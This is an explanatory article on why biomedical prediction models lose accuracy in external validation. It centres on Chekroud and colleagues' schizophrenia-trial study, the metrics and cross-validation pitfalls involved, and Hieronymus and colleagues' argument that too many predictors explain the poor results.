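# Why biomedical prediction models with high reported accuracy often fail in the next clinical study

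## What does a model's reported accuracy measure?

A clinical prediction model is a rule, fitted to the records of past patients, that uses facts about a new patient to predict an outcome or its probability. These facts, such as age, blood pressure, a symptom score or a laboratory value, are called predictors. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as a stroke, a relapse or a response to a drug. Researchers publish thousands of these models a year. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease alone, and say that doctors routinely use very few published models.

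A model's reported accuracy depends on which patients the researchers tested it on and on the formula they used to turn right and wrong predictions into a number. Accuracy often falls when researchers test the model on patients from another study, and the drop can be large even when the studies are similar. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) found that models that predicted patients' response to antipsychotic drugs did little better than chance in other trials.

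### Fitting a model and testing it

Logistic regression is the traditional method in medicine and shows the principle. Each predictor has a weight. To get a patient's probability, one multiplies each predictor's value by its weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_p x_p)}}$$

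The $x$ values are the patient's predictors and the $\theta$ values are the weights. Researchers fit the model by searching for the weights that make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. Random forests and neural networks are more complex than a weighted sum, but fitting them also means adjusting the model until its predictions match recorded outcomes.

Those outcomes depend partly on the predictors and partly on chance, and the search does not separate the two. With many weights and few patients, some weights end up fitting coincidences in the dataset, such as the three oldest women all recovering. Statisticians call this overfitting. It raises the score on patients in the dataset and lowers it on new ones.

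Collins and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy is inflated when it is tested on the same patients used to fit it. They used data from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They predicted death from four real predictors (age, sex, systolic blood pressure and a coma score) and ten columns of pure noise. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, where 0.50 is chance. A model fitted to the whole dataset had an AUC of 0.815. They then drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 samples at each size, and fitted and scored a new model on each sample. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was far too high. In very large samples the excess almost disappeared.

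So researchers hold some patients back. The simplest way is one random split, perhaps 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, but this wastes data. Of 200 patients, 140 are too few to fit a stable model and 60 too few to test it, and a researcher who dislikes the result can always split again. Cross-validation gets more out of the same records, because every patient serves in both roles. With 1,000 patients and ten groups it goes like this:

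1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups of 100.
2. Set the first group aside and build a model on the other 900, going through every step of model building afresh, including the choice of predictors.
3. Predict the outcomes of the 100 patients set aside, and compute the score.
4. Put them back, set the second group aside, and carry on until each group has been the test group once.
5. Average the ten scores.
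6. Fit the final model to all 1,000 patients, and report the average from step 5 as its estimated accuracy.

This procedure is called k-fold cross-validation, where k is the number of groups, usually 5 or 10. Many researchers repeat it with new random divisions and average the results, so the estimate depends less on any one division.

Researchers most often make mistakes in step 2. A researcher who picks the best predictors using all 1,000 patients before dividing them lets the test patients influence the model, which is a form of data leakage. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a systematic review of 308 models, found that researchers had either made every such choice inside the loop or fixed the predictors beforehand for only 25 of the 110 cross-validated models.

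Even when researchers do everything right, the average in step 5 is not quite the accuracy of the final model, because it comes from ten temporary models that nobody will use. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) distinguish the final model's error on an unlimited number of new patients from the average error of the modeling procedure. That average covers all the models the procedure would produce from other datasets of the same size, drawn from the same population. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the procedure's average error better than the final model's own error.

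The margin of error for a cross-validated accuracy can also be too small. The ten scores are not independent, because each patient helps to fit nine models and test a tenth, and the usual formula for a confidence interval does not account for this. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 predictors, four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

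### From predictions to a score

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. That share, 10%, is the base rate. An invented model sorts the patients as follows:

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "yes" | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Model predicts "no" | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The common measures all come from these four inner cells.

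- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right: (80 + 720) / 1,000 = 80%.
- Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model finds: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears: 720 / 900 = 80%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here also 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of "yes" predictions that are right: 80 / 260 = 31%.

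A model that predicts "no" for every patient is right about all 900 patients without the outcome and wrong about all 100 with it. Its accuracy is 90%, ten points higher than the first model's, but its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. With two classes, the chance level for balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the base rate, which is the main reason to prefer it to plain accuracy when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

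Balanced accuracy has a blind spot of its own. A patient with a positive result wants to know the 31%, and that figure depends on the base rate $b$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b \times \text{sensitivity}}{b \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-b)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 80% however common the outcome is. Its positive predictions would be correct 80% of the time if half the patients had the outcome, but only about 8% of the time if 2% did. Karvelis, Felsky and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating biomarkers and prediction models with E2P Simulator*, see this as one reason why psychiatric models seem more useful in studies than they prove to be in practice. Researchers commonly test them on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, a proportion that is rare in clinics.

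Most models produce a probability rather than a yes or a no, and sensitivity and specificity exist only once somebody has picked a cut-off. The AUC does without one. Pair each of the 100 cases with each of the 900 non-cases, which makes 90,000 pairs, and count those in which the case has the higher predicted probability. An AUC of 0.80 means that 72,000 pairs are in the right order. (The initials stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off.)

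The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would not change if every predicted probability were divided by 100, even though a patient at 60% risk would now appear to be at 0.6%. The AUC therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. An overfitted model's probabilities are typically too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

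A real model can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies 32 of them to ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data came from 894 women recruited after the model was built, 434 of whom had cancer. ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91 but was poorly calibrated, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. At the recommended cut-off of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers (95% sensitivity) and correctly classified only 296 of the 460 benign tumours (64% specificity). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 80%, the same as that of the invented model above, although the two models make quite different mistakes. ADNEX's mistakes are preferable for this decision, because a 10% cut-off means accepting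 up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Doctors and patients seldom give sensitivity and specificity equal weight, as balanced accuracy does.

Specialists disagree about whether the AUC is misleading, though both sides want a measure of clinical benefit reported next to it. Karvelis and colleagues count it among the measures that can mislead, because it ignores the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it correctly measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, whether the outcome is rare or common. They add that it does not measure usefulness, and that no AUC value shows that a model is fit for clinical use.

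### The ladder of tests

Researchers can compute any of these measures on any set of patients, and the choice of patients matters at least as much as the choice of measure. An AUC of 0.80 on the training data is a very different finding from an AUC of 0.80 on patients in another country.

| Test | Patients who supply the score | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same patients who supplied the weights | How closely does the model match records it already fits? |
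| Cross-validation | Held-back patients from the same study | How well would this procedure do on more patients from the same source? |
| Another site or period | Patients from a hospital, or from years, outside the fitting data | Does the accuracy survive a change of place or time? |
| Another study | Patients recruited and assessed under a different protocol | Does it survive a change in who takes part and in how staff measure things? |
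| Prospective randomised trial | New patients, some of whose doctors use the model | Do patients fare better when doctors use it? |

The third and fourth rows are external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a different study, place or period. The model has to be finished because if researchers adjust it after seeing the new patients' results, those patients have become training data.

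Researchers who have several datasets at once can get some of the benefit earlier. They fit a model on all the trials but one, test it on the trial left out, and repeat until each trial has been left out once. This is leave-one-trial-out validation, which Collins and colleagues describe under the more general name internal-external cross-validation. It works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each group is a whole trial, hospital or region instead of a random set of patients. One of their examples is the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19. Its developers had 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK and left out one region at a time. The AUC in the omitted region stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. Because all the data came from one country in one epidemic, these results are better evidence for using the model elsewhere in the UK than for using it abroad.

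In machine learning, "validation data" can mean either the data researchers use to tune a model's settings or the data they use to test the finished model. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the current reporting standard for prediction models, avoids "validation" because of this ambiguity and uses "evaluation" instead. A paper that describes its model as "validated" may have gone no further than the second row.

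The randomised trial in the last row compares patients whose care follows the model with patients who receive standard care, whereas every earlier test compares predictions with outcomes. A model can predict accurately and still make no difference in a trial, for instance because the doctors had already guessed who was at risk or had no better treatment to offer. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of the literature, advises doctors generally not to use a model that has had no external validation. It supports cautious use with similar patients after success in one similar setting, and confident use of the predictions after consistent success across several settings. Before a model decides treatment, there should be evidence that it improves care.

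### Patients from the same source

Cross-validation ranks low on the ladder because it assumes, as Bates and colleagues state, that all patients, old and new, are independent draws from a single distribution $P$. This distribution describes how common each combination of predictors is and how often patients with that combination have the outcome. Under this assumption, the study's 1,000 patients are a sample from $P$, and the score applies to new patients drawn from $P$.

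Randomly dividing the patients within one study makes the assumption true. The 100 patients in the test group differ from the other 900 only by chance. All of them met the same entry criteria, had their symptoms rated by the same staff, and had the same treatments available in the same years. If the model relies on some peculiarity of these conditions, that peculiarity is present in all ten groups and raises the score in every test.

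A second study draws its data from a different distribution than the first. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to expect this: patient populations differ, even between centres with the same entry criteria; measurements differ; and both change over time. They describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at the specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

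How much such a shift between studies harms a model's performance depends on which part of $P$ has changed. If only the base rate differs, and cases and non-cases otherwise look the same, then sensitivity, specificity and the AUC don't change, but the predicted probabilities are systematically too high or too low, and the positive predictive value moves with the base rate. If instead the link between predictors and outcome has changed, so that a high symptom score goes with recovery in one trial and with persistent illness in the next, the model's weights are wrong and its ranking of patients fails as well. Repeatedly re-dividing the first study's patients reveals neither problem, because all of them were drawn from that study's distribution.

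## What did Chekroud and colleagues do, and what did they find?

Researchers can test how well a model will do in the next study by building it in one trial and scoring it in others. Few teams can do this, because patient records from randomised trials are scarce and expensive. Chekroud and colleagues got records through the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, an archive of more than 246 clinical trials whose records outside researchers can apply to use. They built the same kind of model in each of five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, then scored the models in four ways, two of which used patients from other trials.

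### Five trials from one company

Janssen, the drug-making arm of Johnson & Johnson, paid for all five trials, which enrolled 1,962 patients aged 12 to 81 between March 2004 and March 2009 at 194 sites in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The researchers chose these trials because they were so alike. Every patient had a current schizophrenia diagnosis under the same diagnostic manual, and every trial randomly assigned patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo. Staff in all five trials rated symptoms at week 4 on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which scores 30 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme), so totals run from 30 to 210.

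The analysis covers the 1,513 patients who had ratings both at the start and at week 4. The other 449 (23%) lacked at least one of these ratings, in most cases presumably because they had left the trial. The trial names below are the researchers' own.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Mean PANSS total at the start | In remission at week 4 | PANSS down by at least 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 103 | 47% | 82% |
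| Adults, chronic #1 | 430 | 92 | 30% | 48% |
| Adults, chronic #2 | 481 | 93 | 32% | 55% |
| Older adults | 99 | 91 | 24% | 32% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 90 | 32% | 26% |
| All | 1,513 | 94 | 34% | 54% |

The main outcome was remission, based on the criteria of the Remission in Schizophrenia Working Group, which require a score of 3 (mild) or lower on eight core symptoms, such as delusions and blunted affect. The full criteria also require these low scores to last six months, which can't be checked at week 4, so "remission" here describes a patient's state on one day. Remission also differs from improvement, because a patient who starts just above the threshold can cross it with a small change, while one who starts very ill can improve a great deal and still miss it. In the teenage trial, 58 patients were in remission, but only 47 had a total score at least 25% lower than at the start.

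The "first episode" trial is mislabelled. It is the trial Canuso and colleagues reported in *Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study of Paliperidone Extended-Release and Quetiapine in Inpatients* (2009), which recruited adults with a recent flare-up of schizophrenia who needed hospital care. A summary in NEJM Clinician describes their disease as chronic and gives a mean illness duration of 10 years. All three trials of non-elderly adults therefore enrolled people with long-standing illness. The mislabelled trial differed from the other two in admitting only patients who were markedly ill and agitated or hostile.

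Treatment in this trial also changed before the outcome was measured. For the first 14 days, patients took only paliperidone, quetiapine (another antipsychotic) or placebo, apart from drugs for agitation, sleep and movement side effects. From day 15, their doctors could add other psychiatric drugs, including other antipsychotics. More than half of the patients in each drug group received additional drugs, as did two thirds of those on placebo who reached this phase. By week 4, some patients in the placebo group had been taking the antipsychotics olanzapine or haloperidol.

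The models covered placebo patients as well as treated ones. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025), which used the same archive, lists 1,475 patients in these five trials, 262 of them (18%) on placebo. Across the 18 placebo-controlled trials in that paper's own analysis, 36% of patients on an antipsychotic were in remission at week 4, against 31% of those on placebo. The models therefore mostly predict who will be well after four weeks in a trial, and only a small part of what they predict can be who benefits from the drug.

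The two teams report different numbers for the trial in teenagers. Hieronymus and colleagues count 156 patients with a week-4 rating, 72 of them in remission (46%), while Chekroud and colleagues count 182, with 58 in remission (32%). Including more patients cannot reduce the number of remissions, so the teams must have applied the criteria differently or used different ratings. In the other four trials, their remission counts differ by at most ten.

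### A registered plan and 217 predictors

The team registered the study design, outcome measure and cross-validation plan in August 2016 and got access to the data in January 2017, so they could not have based the plan on results they had already seen. In May 2023, about three months after first submitting the paper to *Science*, they filed what they describe as minor updates to the plan.

They used as predictors every variable that all five trials had recorded at the start and that was available for more than 80% of patients. These included age and other demographics, psychiatric history, PANSS ratings, a rating of overall severity, scales for movement side effects, and blood and urine test results. They also included the treatment, with doses converted to equivalent amounts of paliperidone.

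They then added interaction terms, which multiply a predictor by the treatment group. These terms let the model weight a symptom differently for patients on the drug and patients on placebo. Without them, a model can predict who will recover but not who will recover because of the drug. This brought the total to 217 predictors. In the trial of older adults, that was more than two predictors per patient and about nine for each of the 24 remissions.

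### How the elastic net works

Ordinary logistic regression breaks down in that situation. With more predictors than patients, it can usually reproduce the recorded outcomes perfectly, in endlessly many ways, and nearly all of those sets of weights are useless for anyone else. Chekroud and colleagues used the elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large weights. In a standard notation, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

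$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta) + \lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j|\theta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\theta_j^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $\ell(\theta)$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model fits the recorded outcomes better. The part in square brackets is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary logistic regression. At a very large $\lambda$ every weight is zero, and the model gives each patient the same probability, the base rate. In between, a predictor gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty its weight adds.

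The other setting, $\alpha$, controls the balance between two penalties on the predictors' weights. The penalty on the sum of absolute values pushes the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero, which drops them from the model. The penalty on the sum of squares makes predictors that carry the same information share the weight. For example, if two symptom ratings are nearly identical, giving one a weight of 0.6 and the other zero produces the same sum of absolute values as giving each 0.3, but the sum of squares is 0.36 instead of 0.18. Sharing the weight helps with PANSS data, where many ratings rise and fall together, because the model then depends less on which of two similar ratings happened to look better in one dataset.

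The best values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ aren't known in advance, so the team tried 400 combinations in each trial. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times for each combination, fitting 100 models per combination and 40,000 per trial. For yes-or-no outcomes, they kept the combination with the highest average AUC and used it to fit one final model to all the trial's patients. Their reported cross-validated score comes from the same folds they used to pick the settings, which can make it slightly too high.

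### Four tests

They scored each trial's model by balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.50, first on its own training data and then in cross-validation. They then tested each final model on each of the other four trials, which gave 20 more scores, and leave-one-trial-out validation gave another five. They computed a confidence interval for each of the 35 scores by resampling the patients, and adjusted for the number of tests so that, on average, no more than 5% of the scores declared better than chance would be false positives.

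| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| One trial to another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Four trials to the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Across the five trials, 34% of patients were in remission at week 4. If a model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a balanced accuracy of 0.72 means that 57% of the patients it predicts will be in remission actually are. At 0.60 the figure is 44%, and at 0.54 it is 38%, four percentage points better than picking patients at random.

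Pooling data from several trials did not help. In the leave-one-trial-out test, the models trained on between 1,032 and 1,414 patients of several kinds, compared with between 99 and 481 in a single trial, but their average was still 0.54. In the paired test, the three pairs that beat chance were all among the three trials of non-elderly adults, and they did not consistently beat chance under other definitions of the outcome.

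### Where the accuracy went

Average balanced accuracy was 0.72 on the training data, 0.60 in cross-validation within the same trial, and 0.54 in the other trials. Two thirds of the fall occurred within the original trial, so differences between trials can't explain that part. It is the usual gap between a model's accuracy on the patients it was fitted to and its accuracy on other patients.

The "high accuracy" within the trial in Chekroud and colleagues' abstract is the training score. Readers can easily mistake it for the accuracy that published models report, which usually comes from cross-validation or a held-back group. In cross-validation, the models were weak even within their own trials, averaging 0.60, and two of the five were not distinguishable from chance. A team with access to only one of the trials could have published a cross-validated accuracy of 0.67 at best. The study is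 therefore much better evidence that weak models get weaker than that strong models collapse.

The apparent advantage over chance fell by more than half, from 0.10 in cross-validation to 0.04 in patients from other trials.

In trials this small, chance alone can produce scores noticeably above or below 0.5. If someone tossed a coin for each of the 99 older adults, the balanced accuracy would fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 of 100 attempts. For the 481 patients in the larger chronic trial, the range would be about 0.45 to 0.55. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.54 would usually fail a significance test in each of the five trials, so "3 of 20" partly reflects how small the trials are. The average across trials is more informative. Five coin-toss scores, one per trial, would average between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95 of 100 attempts, and the leave-one-trial-out average was 0.54.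 That suggests a faint real signal, too small to be useful to a doctor. The abstract describes the models as performing "no better than chance" outside their own trial, but the phrase in the discussion, "little better than chance", fits the numbers better.

### Other outcomes, another algorithm, an earlier version

Schizophrenia researchers define a good outcome in several ways, and a model might fail on one definition and work on another. The team therefore repeated all four tests with three alternatives: a fall in the PANSS total of at least 25%, a fall of at least 50%, and the percentage change itself. The percentages need to be calculated from the points above 30, the lowest possible total. A patient who goes from 94 to 70 has lost 24 points, which is 26% of 94 but 38% of the 64 points above the minimum. The share of patients counted as successes was 20% with the 50% threshold and 54%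 with the 25% threshold. The pattern across the four tests was the same for all three alternatives.

They also replaced the elastic net with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a patient. Each tree is built from a random resample of the patients and considers only a few randomly chosen predictors at each question, so the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A forest can find combinations that a weighted sum misses, for example that a symptom matters only in younger patients. It can also come close to memorising its training patients, because a tree with enough questions leaves very few patients in each branch. The forests did much better than the elastic net on the training data, which the researchers attributed to excessive overfitting. Otherwise, the results showed the same pattern. According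 to Hieronymus and colleagues, the forests used 137 predictors and 20 settings, and averaged 0.53 when tested on a left-out trial. The more flexible method therefore did not improve predictions outside the training data, at least with these predictors and this number of patients.

An earlier version of the study, the conference abstract *WHY VALIDATION MATTERS* (Chekroud, 2018), applied the elastic net to the same number of trials and nearly the same number of patients (1,511). It used 125 predictors, and its outcome was a 25% fall in PANSS.

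| Test | 2018: 25% fall in PANSS, 125 predictors | 2024: remission, 217 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.75–1.00 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Half of the trial held back | 0.48–0.61 | none reported |
| Cross-validation | 0.50–0.74 | 0.56–0.67 |
| One trial to another | 0.51–0.54 (average for each model) | 0.48–0.61 (single pairs) |
| Four trials to the fifth | 0.49–0.59 | 0.50–0.58 |

The models' scores on other trials barely changed between the two versions, which makes it less likely that those scores depend on one choice of outcome or predictors. Scores within the trials where the models were trained changed a good deal. One 2018 model classified all of its training patients correctly, but the models showed no comparable accuracy on other trials.

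The row for the held-back half is the most informative, and the main results of 2024 include no equivalent. Chekroud fitted a model on half of a trial's patients and tested it on the other half. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, almost the same range as for a trial not used in training. Part of the reason is that half a trial provides very little training data, about 50 patients in the case of the older adults. Even so, these models did poorly on patients from the same sites, under the same protocol, in the same years. Chekroud concluded that estimates from a single trial are "drastically higher" than results on independent trials. This is true of the training scores and the best cross-validated scores, but not of the scores on the held-back halves.

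### How others retold the result

Most retellings start from the training score. In the summary that *Science* printed with the paper, an editor wrote that such models "routinely achieve perfect performance in one dataset". That does not describe the paper's main results, in which the highest score of any elastic net model for remission was 0.77. The phrase may come from the random forests or from an outcome reported in the supplement, since the 2018 abstract did include a score of 100%. In a press release titled *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific*, the University of Cologne wrote that the models "predict very accurately" whether a drug works. Frederike Petzschner, a neuroscientist at Brown University, describes predictions within a single trial as "well above chance" in her slides *From Snapshots to Dynamics*. That is true of the training scores but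 of only some of the cross-validated ones.

Other accounts exaggerate the failure. The *Psychiatric News* article *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* reported that no model beat chance in an independent sample and that models tested on another trial "failed to break 50%". The average was 54%, the best pair reached 61%, and five of the 25 tests on other trials were significantly above chance. The headline is more accurate than the article, which also repeats the wrong label and describes one trial as a study of young adults with first-episode psychosis, although the patients' mean age was about 36.

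The claim has also become broader. The University of Augsburg, in *AI-based clinical predication models cannot be generalised* (2024), announced that models built from large datasets cannot be transferred to other patients, without mentioning schizophrenia in that sentence. The study covered one disease, one company's trials, one set of routinely collected predictors and outcomes at four weeks. Chekroud and colleagues called their findings "a potential concern for prediction models throughout medicine". That concern is a reason to test other models, but the study has no results for them.

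### The researchers' interests

Adam Chekroud, who led the study, is president and co-founder of Spring Health, a company that uses prediction tools to match people with mental health care. Chekroud owns equity in the company and is the lead inventor on three patent submissions on treating depression. Two other authors, Matt Hawrilenko and Julia Bondar, work for the company and own equity in it, and a fourth, John Krystal, owns stock. Krystal and another author, Harlan Krumholz, also reported ties to Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary paid for the trials.

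These interests mostly make the negative result more credible, because a company that sells prediction would seem to gain little from showing that prediction fails. But they make the paper's case for one remedy less credible. The paper suggests building and using models inside a single large mental health care system, which Spring Health is in a position to do.

Chekroud and his colleagues wrote that they, like the rest of the field, hope machine learning will eventually help to allocate treatments. "My Ph.D. dissertation was on this topic; I want these models to succeed," Chekroud told *Psychiatric News*. He compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, whose successes doctors know not to celebrate early. Two of the co-authors, Alkomiet Hasan and Nikolaos Koutsouleris, later worked on *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, a study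 of 917 patients in two cohorts. Its models of remission after three months reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.66 in the cohort they had not been fitted to, about as high as the best cross-validated score in the 2024 paper.

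## Why did the schizophrenia models fail in other trials?

The models' average score was weak even on held-back patients from their own trial (0.60), and it fell to 0.54 on patients from other trials. Differences between the trials can explain only that fall.

### Three explanations from the original team

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients, that the data may lack the information needed to predict outcomes, and that how patients fare may depend on how staff ran each trial.

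People diagnosed with schizophrenia are at very different stages of illness, and researchers can fit a model only to the patients they have. The teenagers were 15 years old on average and the older adults nearly 70, so a weight for age fitted to the teenagers is meaningless for the older adults. Entry rules also narrow the range of patients. In the trial mislabelled "first episode", Canuso and colleagues admitted only patients with a combined score of at least 17 on five PANSS ratings (hostility, excitement, tension, uncooperativeness and poor impulse control), so a model fitted to those patients contains no information about calm ones.

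Differences between patients don't seem to be the main cause, because the models also failed between trials with similar patients. In the two trials labelled "chronic", patients averaged 37 years old in both, and starting severity and remission rates were almost the same. Both appear to be among the three trials pooled in *Efficacy and Tolerability of Oral Paliperidone Extended-Release Tablets* (2008), which describes them as six-week, fixed-dose studies with similar designs. Yet no pair of trials scored above 0.61, and Chekroud and colleagues saw little evidence that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials.

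Missing information is a better candidate explanation, because it would lower accuracy inside a trial as well as outside it. The 217 predictors did not include the patients' social circumstances, which had predicted outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis. Chekroud and colleagues also mention data on how a patient's symptoms rise and fall together over time, though collecting it might delay treatment. They see little evidence that brain scans or genetic tests would help. Joshua Gordon, then the outgoing director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, was more open to new kinds of data. He told Psychiatric News that researchers need to supplement clinical records with information they now lack.

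Everyone in a trial shares its protocol, so a model fitted to one trial can't estimate the protocol's effect. Pooling four trials gives only four protocols to compare. Chekroud and colleagues doubted that differences in how staff ran the trials mattered much, because large companies run such trials to similar standards, far more uniformly than ordinary clinics treat patients.

That argument is weaker for the mislabelled trial, where doctors could add other antipsychotics from day 15. Canuso and colleagues found that, from then on, symptoms improved by about the same amount in all three groups (8.8 points on paliperidone, 10.2 on quetiapine and 8.9 on placebo). By week 4, "placebo" in this trial often meant two weeks without an antipsychotic followed by two weeks with one. A placebo weight fitted to this trial would therefore be wrong for others, as would the interaction terms that multiply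 other predictors by treatment, but the weights for symptoms don't have this problem.

Trials can also differ by chance. If one hospital in a trial happens to recruit the most agitated patients and also those who recover fastest, agitation will predict recovery in that trial but not in others.

### Too many predictors

Hieronymus and colleagues argue that 217 predictors were too many for the number of patients, which could have made the models fail regardless of differences between trials.

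A model's weights are estimated from data, so every added predictor brings some estimation error, and only informative predictors also improve the ranking of patients. If a researcher keeps adding predictors, starting with the best, accuracy on new patients rises, levels off and then falls. Statisticians call this the peaking phenomenon. Accuracy on the training data usually keeps rising, so a researcher who looks only at that score has an incentive to add more predictors.

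A simplified case gives a sense of scale. Take $n$ patients, half of whom recover, and $p$ unrelated predictors, each with a standard deviation of 1. Give each predictor a weight equal to the difference between its average in the patients who recovered and its average in the others. If $\Delta$ is the true distance between the two groups over all predictors combined, the balanced accuracy on new patients is approximately

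$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4p/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below $x$. The term $4p/n$ is the accumulated error in the weights, because each weight has an error variance of $4/n$ and there are $p$ of them. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.5. With unlimited patients the balanced accuracy would be 0.60. With 1,200 patients and 33 predictors it is 0.58. Add 184 useless predictors, which leave $\Delta$ unchanged, and it drops to 0.55.

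Hieronymus and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on data from real patients. They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials of risperidone and paliperidone from the same archive, including the five trials that Chekroud and colleagues used. The 18 trials had 4,634 patients with a rating at week 4, or at week 5 if the trial had no week 4 visit. They chose 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS ratings at the start, age, sex, and whether the patient received an antipsychotic or placebo. Then they added columns of random numbers until they had as many predictors as the original study, which used 217 for the elastic net and 137 for the random forest.

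They also removed any effect of differences between trials by drawing training and test patients at random from all 18 trials, in groups as large as those in the original leave-one-trial-out test.

| Method | 33 predictors | 33 predictors plus random numbers | Chekroud and colleagues, left-out trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Useless predictors alone were therefore enough to reproduce the poor scores. This doesn't prove that they caused the original poor scores, and the team later changed its wording on this point. In April 2024, three months after the *Science* paper, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* that the original result "more likely reflects the peaking phenomenon". In the published version of 2025, they called the phenomenon a sufficient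 explanation and acknowledged that differences between trials may also have contributed.

### Why the elastic net did not drop the useless predictors

The elastic net can set weights to zero, so in principle it should discard random numbers. Hieronymus and colleagues tested how well it does this on 3,300 simulated datasets of 250 to 25,000 patients. They knew which predictors were informative, so they could calculate the best accuracy any model could achieve and compare the elastic net and ordinary logistic regression with it. The percentages below are shares of that best accuracy, presumably measured from chance level, because otherwise a coin toss would score at least 50%.

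| Informative predictors | Useless predictors | Correlation of each informative predictor with the outcome | Training patients | Elastic net | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 400 | 100% | 76% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.35 | 400 | 94% | 72% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.20 | 400 | 79% | 60% |
| 50 | 450 | 0.15 | 1,600 | 93% | 66% |
| 50 | 450 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 41% | 31% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 57% | 57% |

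When predictors are strong, the elastic net needs only a few hundred patients to separate informative predictors from useless ones. When correlations are only 0.05, it can't do this even with 1,600 patients, which is more than any model in the original study had. Removing two thirds of the useless predictors helps more than the elastic net's penalty does.

Researchers have studied symptoms, blood tests and demographics in psychiatric patients for decades. The team concludes that a strong linear predictor among them would be easy to detect, so probably none exists and the remaining predictors are weak or complicated. This seems right for single predictors with a linear effect, but the simulations didn't test any other kind. Finding weak predictors by trial and error is hopeless, since there are more than $10^{39}$ ways to choose 33 predictors out of 217.

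### Does the explanation fit?

The random numbers in the experiment are a worst case. The predictors Chekroud and colleagues used beyond those 33 were real measurements, such as the number of past hospital stays, and some were probably slightly informative.

The choice of the 33 also slightly favours the smaller model, because Hieronymus and colleagues had already worked with these trials and picked the 33 partly for their promise in previous and preliminary analyses. Symptom ratings are an obvious choice anyway, since eight of them define remission.

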